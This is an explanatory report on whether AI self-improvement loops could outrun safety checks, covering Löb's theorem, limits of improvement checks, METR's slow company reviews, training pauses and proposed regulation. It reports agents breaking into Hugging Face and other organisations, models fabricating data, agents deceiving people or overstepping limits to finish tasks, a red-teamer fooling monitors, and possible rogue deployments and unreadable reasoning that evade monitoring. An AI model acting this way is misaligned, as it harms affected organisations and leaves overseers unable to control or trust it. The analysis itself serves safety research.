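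*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that any system of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a new program succeeds where the old one fails, the system may have to prove that the old one would never finish. No fixed set of sound axioms is enough to prove this in every case.

### Why a system can't vouch for its equal

A self-improving system may build a successor that will make many decisions itself. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, the underlying question is how the first agent can trust later ones to keep goals similar to its own. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised version of this question in 2013.

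In their version, an agent and its successor reason from the same axioms, T. The successor acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. The first agent can confirm that the successor follows this rule by reading its code. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it must also assume that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks this step. If T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then T can already prove φ. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T can prove L, then φ is true."

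1. Suppose T accepts the principle that if it proves φ, then φ is true.
2. If T could prove L, it could also prove that L is provable. Together these give φ. So T can prove that if L is provable, φ is provable too.
3. By the principle in step 1, it follows that if L is provable, φ is true. That is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
4. Since T has proved L, L is provable, and φ follows.

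The argument works for any φ, so an agent that accepted the principle for every action could "prove" that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The agent could instead examine each of its successor's proofs, but it would have to see every decision in advance, leaving little reason to build a more capable successor. It could also give the successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. But each generation would then reason less powerfully than the last, and eventually there would be no axioms left to give up.

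Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle. In one, each generation relies on the next under a condition that it can confirm for any particular generation but can't prove for all of them at once. This avoids a contradiction, and every generation keeps a minimum level of reasoning power. A drawback is that the agents in the worked example also conclude that standard set theory contradicts itself.

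A second method, parametric polymorphism, adds an unknown number k to the axioms. If a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its parent accepts that the action is safe for k − 1. Mathematicians outside the system can make k as large as they like, but it isn't clear what k would mean to the agent. A third line of work replaces proof with probability, so that a system can hold nearly accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction. As of 2013, nobody had turned this into an account of how an agent should act.

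The Löbian obstacle limits what can be guaranteed about an AI's successor. It doesn't prevent or slow the training of one, because language models don't choose their actions by proving theorems from fixed axioms. Even an ideal reasoner that understood every line of its successor's code could not prove in general that the successor's reasoning was sound, and developers can't understand neural networks that thoroughly.

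### A check that always gives an answer

A developer can also let a separate program, such as a test suite or an AI that reviews code, approve changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* analyses how good such a check could be. In its model, the current agent and each proposed replacement are both programs. The check receives both and must always finish with a yes or a no. Each program also has a "true score", which measures how good it is and may be impossible to compute.

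Ideally, the check would never approve a replacement that is no better than the current system, and never reject one that is better. A check that rejects everything meets the first condition and one that approves everything meets the second, but no check meets both.

The proof needs only a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1, and scores 0 if it prints anything else or never finishes. Suppose that a perfect check exists and that the current agent prints 0. Someone then submits a replacement with these instructions:

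1. Run the check on this program, as a proposed replacement for the current agent.
2. If the check approves, print 0.
3. If the check rejects, print 1.

A replacement program can be written to perform better than the current agent only if the check rejects it. The program can refer to its own code in this way because of a standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem. If the check approves the program, it has approved something no better than the current agent, and if it rejects the program, it has turned down a real improvement.

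The argument extends to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program can score higher than another. This first theorem is, by the paper's own account, close to a restatement of one that Henry Rice published in 1953. It also rules out several workarounds. A check can't avoid the problem by looking for just one improvement in a list of proposals. A random check that may be wrong up to a third of the time on any given change fails too, because a slower program could make it reliable by working through every possible run of coin flips and taking the majority answer. Keeping the check's code secret makes it harder to write a program that defeats the check, but an AI that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them.

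All of this concerns checks that must work for every possible program, and a developer needs much less than that. If an AI may change only one setting, with ten possible values, a developer can try all ten on whatever tests matter. The theorem also doesn't apply when both the length of each run and the number of proposals are limited, because the check can then run every proposal and compare the results. A program built to defeat the check would have to run the whole check inside itself, which would take longer than the time limit allows.

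Developers can also tolerate some mistakes. The result about random checks shows that none can limit its chance of error on every conceivable change. A check could still be right about 999 in 1,000 of the changes an AI proposes, yet be unreliable on contrived ones. Whether that is good enough depends largely on whether the AI has learned to contrive such changes. A check that consults a person also falls outside the theorem, since a person isn't a program that is certain to finish.

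### When the score rises and the system gets worse

Time limits make a perfect check possible, but only for the score within the limit. In an example adapted from *The Self-Improvement Problem*, an agent at first solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the test. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and gets one more wrong.

| Changes accepted | Solved in time (test score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | True score |
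|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The check correctly approves every change because the test score rises each time, but the agent ends up half as good as it was. The example involves no deception. A test with a longer limit would expose the loss immediately, so the paper recommends running one occasionally. It leaves open how far the true score could fall between long tests if the AI learned when to expect them.

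Even when a higher score reflects a real gain, it may not show what has improved. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes a system that finds solutions faster from one that can reach solutions it couldn't reach before. In Lu's experiment, a search program that repairs small logic programs with eight inputs can solve 2,187 different problems. If the checker responds to each failed attempt with an input that the attempt got wrong, the average number of attempts that need checking falls from 1,094 to about 10, but the program still solves the same 2,187 problems. If the program may edit only the lowest layer of the logic, it can solve only 81, and better searching can't raise that number.

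Someone checking safety would want to know which kind of gain had occurred, because new permissions can let a system do things that no earlier examination covered. The experiment involved no neural networks, and the two kinds of gain would be much harder to tell apart in a language model. Lu also points out that a higher test score doesn't by itself show that a successor will do better in real use. Showing this requires fresh tests and an allowance for how much real use differs from them.

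In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a coding agent's benchmark score can also be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. They propose a measure of that potential inspired by the clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

### Whether a loop stops when it outruns its checks

If these checks are so limited, perhaps an AI that improves too fast for them stops improving. Chen and colleagues give the fullest case for this in their survey, arguing that the reliability of the signal that replaces human judgement limits how far a loop can get.

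Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable of these signals, followed by tests that run a program, AI judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. The most successful self-improvement has come from the first two. They describe this as a pattern in the papers they read, not a measured law.

In the Mirror Loop study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new content fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round led them to add new content again. Other loops can make a model worse. A model that rewards its own confident answers reinforces its confident mistakes, and a model that trains repeatedly on its own output can forget rare cases.

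Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make a similar case on theoretical grounds in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that there is no reason to expect a model to improve by learning to reproduce its predecessor's output, because nothing in that process defines improvement. AI has made it very easy to propose changes, so they expect the bottleneck to be deciding which proposals are good.

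The survey cites an earlier version of this argument, in which a loop degenerates if the share of outside information falls towards zero. Zenil and colleagues now consider that too strong. In their simplest model, each generation learns from a mixture of its predecessor's output and outside data, and the outside data removes a matching share of whatever remains of the original error. Suppose the outside share is a half in the first generation, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. By the 99th generation the share is only 1 per cent, but only 1 per cent of the original error remains. If the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, more than half of the error always remains. A loop can therefore work with a shrinking share of outside data, provided the share doesn't shrink too quickly.

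The correction doesn't have to come from people. Zenil and colleagues point out that an AI could run experiments, read instruments and submit its ideas to independent tests with hardly any human involvement.

The survey's evidence is about internal checks. If these no longer distinguish better changes from worse ones, a self-improvement loop will probably stall or go wrong. The same reasoning doesn't apply when an outside safety examiner falls behind, because the loop doesn't use the examiner's findings to choose its changes.

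### Why capability is quicker to check than safety

A runaway depends on whether developers can check capability much faster than anyone can check safety. In many cases they probably can. Developers can show that a model can repair a program by having it repair one. Showing that the model is safe requires evidence that it won't do anything dangerous in any situation it is likely to encounter.

Suppose one version of a model solves 60 per cent of coding tasks and the next solves 70 per cent. Testing each version on about 500 tasks is enough to show that the difference is unlikely to be luck. But if a model completes 1,000 tasks without doing anything dangerous, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of dangerous actions is below about 3 in 1,000, even if those tasks are typical of real use. A company that runs a million tasks a day could still have nearly 3,000 dangerous actions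 daily.

A system's capability can also improve when the check is poor. Suppose that of a hundred proposed changes, 50 improve the system by one unit and 50 make it worse by one unit, and the check judges 60 per cent of each kind correctly. It approves 30 good changes and 20 bad ones, for a net gain of ten units. But if one of those 20 gave the system a hidden tendency to sabotage its successors, the 30 good changes would not remove that tendency and might make it more dangerous.

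Selection makes this worse because the loop drops a model that underperforms on a capability test but keeps one that behaves badly only when nobody is testing it. The loop may also change a safety control. Chen and colleagues describe work arguing that an agent with enough access to its own software could alter any control that runs inside it, so the control has to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

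Some safety properties can be tested quickly. SciIntegrity-Bench, which Chen and colleagues also describe, gives models research tasks in which the only right answer is to admit failure. Seven leading models failed 34.2 per cent of the time, and all seven made up data when it was missing. A developer could run this test in every cycle and reject changes that made the model less honest. This would catch the kind of fabrication the test covers, but as the example of the ten tasks shows, a system could improve on such a test while getting worse elsewhere.

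The impossibility theorem applies to both capability and safety, so it doesn't support a distinction between them. Capability is easier to check in practice because developers can accept good average performance on a finite set of tests, while even one bad failure may be unacceptable for safety.

A runaway needs this difference in speed. In the earlier example, the developer's cycles start at 90 days and shrink by a fifth each time, while an outside check takes 14 days. If the developer's internal check takes one day and must finish before the next cycle begins, the tenth to the twenty-first cycles are shorter than the outside check but longer than the internal one. Those cycles take eight weeks in total, during which the developer adopts twelve changes, progress keeps accelerating and the examiner falls behind. After that, no cycle can be shorter than a day, so progress levels off at 10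 per cent a day unless the gain from each cycle grows.

If the internal check also took 14 days, no cycle could be shorter than the outside check, so the examiner would keep up. The examiner would also keep up if the outside check took only a day. The runaway happens only because the internal check is much faster than the outside one and the developer doesn't wait for the outside result.

### Research that is hard to grade

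The gap narrows or disappears in kinds of work where even capability is slow to check. Tan and colleagues compared 22 fields by how a machine could grade practical work in them, from running a test to asking an expert for an opinion. They found fewer self-improvement loops in fields where grading was harder (correlation −0.75). All 33 loops they added to their count in August 2026 were in fields where a program or a simulation could do the grading.

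Knowledge of the field seems to matter less. Models answer about 70 to 80 per cent of exam-style questions correctly in economics, law, history, philosophy and clinical decision-making, yet Tan and colleagues found only one loop across these fields, for a narrow task in law. A loop exists in robotic manipulation, where the models score 12.8. Exam scores overstate the models' practical ability, though. On the six pairs of tests that Tan and colleagues compared, scores for practical work were 35 to 83 points lower than scores for recall. Researchers also prefer problems that are easy to grade, so loops may also work in fields where nobody has built one.

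In AI research, choices about what to study next are especially hard to grade. Chen and colleagues report a test in which twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals, with expert reviewers' scores as the standard. All twelve were too optimistic, and the test's developers concluded that the models weren't yet reliable enough to screen proposals alone. The test also covered only proposals that the models were given. A self-improving system would also have to recognize when a question is no longer worth asking, and it could work on the wrong problem for years even with an honest, accurate check.

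Fast grading of research can mislead too. In ResearchArena, another project in the survey, AI agents conducted studies and wrote papers on them. Automated reviewers that saw only the papers rated the best agent's work as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Those ratings proved too generous when reviews also covered the code and results. A loop that relied on the paper-only reviews would have learned to write convincing papers, even if the research behind them was weak.

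One impressive example on the other side is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of a language model's training for several weeks without human intervention. It chose data and methods, started training runs and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, just behind the best human entry at 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, candidates reached record scores on its internal measure without improving on the external one. The system detected this and began to count a high internal score as evidence against a candidate.

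An AI can sometimes discover that its own check has gone wrong. In this case, however, it had an outside score to compare with, and people had chosen the objective. A research direction may have no such score until the work succeeds or fails months or years later. If the loop has to wait that long, outside examiners have plenty of time to examine the system.

If enough progress comes from changes that a computer can grade, a loop may change a system faster than examiners can check it, even if developers don't automate that judgement. Faster training code and better data can make the next model more capable at many things, including things that nobody graded. People could keep choosing the directions a few times a year while AI made thousands of small changes in between. Much safety research is hard to grade, so AI that is good mainly at gradable work would speed up the developers more than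 the people checking their systems.

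## Whether outside checks can keep up with the pace of change

In the invented example of a developer whose cycles keep shrinking, the outside examiner needed 14 days for each check. Real checks have been much slower. METR's main reviews of AI companies in 2026 took five to sixteen weeks to reach the public.

### How long the checks took

METR worked at Anthropic for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its findings on the pace of the company's research a week later. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August–September and September–October. Even if the first run ended on 1 July and the last on 31 October, the gaps between them averaged 61 days, so Anthropic was finishing new models faster than METR could finish one review.

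The comparison shows only how long outsiders need to answer one difficult question carefully, even with very good access. It does not show that safety checks fell behind each new model. METR was estimating how fast the whole company was progressing, and it could add data from a new model without starting again. Training runs can also overlap. If Anthropic started Model 4 before it finished Model 3, the time from one improvement to the next that builds on it was longer than the gap between the finishing dates.

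METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is closer to a safety check. The report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published its verdict 113 days later, on 5 November. METR found it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't, as Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). By the time METR published this finding, Anthropic had trained two newer models.

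An earlier review shows why some checks can't be hurried. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR answered on 8 May, ten to fourteen weeks later, that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR found at the company six months later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

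METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. Since the release of Opus 4.6, tests had indicated that the model couldn't do the research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. A few months of ordinary use without alarming incidents therefore helped persuade METR. Examiners can't gather that kind of evidence faster by working harder, so if a company replaces its best model every two months, they will never have much of it for the newest one.

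METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR concluded that the companies' own agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a serious effort to shut it down. When METR published the report on 19 May, it expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so its finding about the agents' limits was likely to be out of date soon.

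METR came to think that periodic reviews of a whole company are more promising than checks on a single model at its release. The timing matters for self-improvement because a model may already have helped to build its successor by the time it is checked at release.

The quickest of these reviews covered the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR published the review on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

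| What METR examined | Counting from | METR published | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February risk report | February 2026 | 8 May | 10–14 weeks |
| Internal agents at four companies | End of March | 19 May | 7 weeks |
| The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI's announcement, 21 July | 26 August | 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Models as of 15 July | 5 November | 16 weeks |
| Pace of Anthropic's research | Start of work, 12 August | 5 November | 12 weeks |

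More people would probably shorten some of these times, since METR's team at Anthropic was small, but they wouldn't make a company hand over data or approve a text for publication sooner. The measuring is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached that view in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, after METR tested public models. If each week of testing settles less than it used to, an examiner who keeps to the same schedule does a weaker check.

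### How late people found out

Another way to measure the delay is to look at how long people took to notice incidents. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first. Hugging Face detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was behind it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI then began a broad review of what its models had been doing, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That figure doesn't show how long each had waited to hear.

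OpenAI dealt with its September incident faster. A research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company contained it and stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced the restart 22 days later, on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports. A company can therefore act quickly while people outside it wait much longer to find out.

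Like OpenAI, other developers were slow. KTVU also lists three break-ins by Google's Gemini in May, which Google disclosed on 18 September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. When agents tried to get into a Canadian government website, the research group Transluce said the attempts resembled earlier OpenAI activity but would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Without a developer's records, an outsider may not know which company to ask.

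These incidents matter here because any plan to catch a bad change after adopting it depends on noticing the damage. A week's delay is short compared with today's training cycles, but in four months a company could build a successor or two with the faulty model's help. None of the agents was improving itself, so the incidents are not evidence about acceleration.

### Pauses in training

As of 2026, however, people can still stop the training of the largest models, and companies have paused their own training several times. OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). A September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI used it to repair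 its research environments and tighten their limits on internet access.

Stopping training is easier than checking for problems, though. The eleven-day pause was less than a third as long as METR's quickest review, and OpenAI decided for itself when to restart. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

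Anthropic's pause is harder to interpret because reports differ on what it paused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. But Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models.

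If Anthropic only stopped releasing models, its researchers could still use the unreleased ones to build better ones, and the loop would run as fast as before. Delaying pre-training does slow the loop, but the company can still refine the models it has, improve their harnesses and plan the next training run. Amodei doesn't present the delay as a halt. He wants the industry to slow down, but KTVU quotes him calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

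*Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* (Dima, 2026) reports that Anthropic will reassess in January and may extend the delay. Six weeks is a little over half the time METR spent at the company, so an outside team starting on the day of the announcement might well need the extension.

### Whether AI can do the checking

Checks would keep up more easily if AI did most of the checking, and it already does some of that work quickly. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed before it resumed training.

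Anthropic has tried something similar with its safeguards against misuse. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September, and marked the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but if it holds up, one program can match several hundred people at a real safety task.

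Both tasks suit AI because it is easy to tell whether an agent has escaped or a request has got past the filter. Neither test shows whether a model would misbehave if it had a good chance of getting away with it, which is the more worrying question about a system that helps to build its successor.

METR's review of the four companies suggests that AI was better suited to the developers' work than to the examiners'. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary, both of which an examiner needs. On hard tasks, they also routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or to look as if they had. An AI examiner that behaved this way could report a thorough check it had never carried out. The review dates from the spring, and newer models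 may be better in all these respects.

Shared blind spots weaken any review by copies of one model, and they are a harder problem to solve because an ordinary test of the checker can miss them. Developers can test a checker by planting faults and counting how many it finds. A checker might find 95 out of 100 and miss five that all lie in a blind spot it shares with the model it is examining. If half of that model's real faults lie in the same blind spot, the checker will find only half of them. The 95 per cent figure is accurate only for the faults that people thought to plant.

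A checker from a different company might not share the blind spot. But METR relied partly on Anthropic's own models to analyse the company's data, so its check is a bit less independent than it looks.

People could spot-check the AI examiner's work, but a small sample would probably miss rare harmful changes. Suppose the examiner approves 980 changes, of which ten are harmful. If people examine 30 of the 980 at random, they have only about a 27 per cent chance of finding any of the harmful ones. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to examine about 250. Automation would still save them three-quarters of the reading, but they would have to do the rest at human speed, and the amount would grow with the number of changes.

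Automated monitoring of agents at work looks more promising. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so METR expected them to find monitors very hard to beat. This protection lasts only as long as models need to reason in readable text. If a self-improvement loop found a more efficient way for them to reason without it, the loop might adopt that method because it scored higher, which would remove the best means of monitoring the models.

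### Rules that would make developers wait

If outside checks can't be done fast enough, developers could be required to wait for them. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally. As Mathur describes the plan, government agencies or licensed organisations would do their own testing, and regulators could block internal training as well as commercial releases. Companies would in effect have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

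METR's May review suggests how a strict rule might work. Anthropic's February report would have failed, and the company would have had to keep Opus 4.6 out of use until it made a better argument, even though METR thought the risk was very low. A regulator that often held back harmless models would soon lose political support. But one that accepted correct conclusions on poor evidence would eventually accept a wrong one, because it couldn't tell in advance which were correct.

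The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* explains that Anthropic has also adopted a rule of its own. For the first 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, staff may not use that model for research towards more powerful ones, except for safety research. This rule is the nearest thing yet to a gate on self-improvement, and it lasts as long as the check in the invented example.

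The restriction would slow Anthropic by much less than two weeks, because the older models can keep doing research. If the new model makes research 30 per cent faster than the old one does, 14 days of work with the old model equals about 11 days with the new one, so the company loses about three days. The restriction also ends after 14 days regardless of what anyone has found, and none of METR's reviews was finished that quickly. For now, only Anthropic can enforce it. What counts as exempt is also open to dispute, since better training data can make a model both better behaved and more capable.

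Amodei wants the law to go further and require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026). METR's reviews take about that long. A law covering every American developer would also remove the fear of losing ground to a domestic rival, which matters because, by Amodei's account, the leaders are often only a few months apart.

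Foreign competitors are a harder problem. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If each pause delayed the next American generation by the full length of the pause, and Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, the gap would close after two to six generations. That is probably too pessimistic, since followers who learn from the leaders' models would have less to copy. But a supporter of pauses may still worry about whether competitors will pause too.

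Amodei wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supports the idea, according to ETV Bharat. Embedded evaluators would shorten the checks, but they wouldn't slow anything by themselves. METR's staff described their pipeline of information at Anthropic as relatively narrow, whereas embedded evaluators could look things up themselves instead of waiting for answers. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that METR's assessment was separate from this scheme, so the eleven weeks it took don't show how fast an embedded team could work.

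An evaluator who sees a problem still needs someone with the power to act on it. As long as companies admit evaluators voluntarily, they can also limit what the evaluators see or publish, as Anthropic did with METR's full report of about 100 pages, on the grounds that rivals could use the details. But a team embedded at several competing companies could confirm to each that the others were keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing anyone's methods. Companies that distrust one another might accept a slowdown more readily on those terms.

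Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of progress is meant to give warning before a gate becomes urgent. Zinner explains that a doubled pace counts only if the trend also seems likely to bring further acceleration. A model that could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

The threshold can be met on expectation alone, and on 10 November Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its share sale that it had been met. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Counting expectations is reasonable because evidence arrives slowly, with benchmark scores reflecting research that people finished months earlier, but it makes outside checks harder. METR could at least examine the data on past progress, whereas readers of the filing don't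 know which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expects from them.

Anthropic had admitted, in a version of the filing from eight days earlier, that it had recognised a significant past acceleration only after it happened. Outsiders working from a redacted report will generally recognise an acceleration even later than the company, which has all of its own data.

Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for closer recording of important development work, more security research and more thorough tests of its models' alignment, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

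Earlier versions were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said one-sided promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic could make that change without outside agreement, and could drop the 14-day rule the same way.

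Laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on safety policies like this one, so a voluntary rule can eventually become binding. Amodei's version faces strong opposition in Washington. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed his earlier call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.
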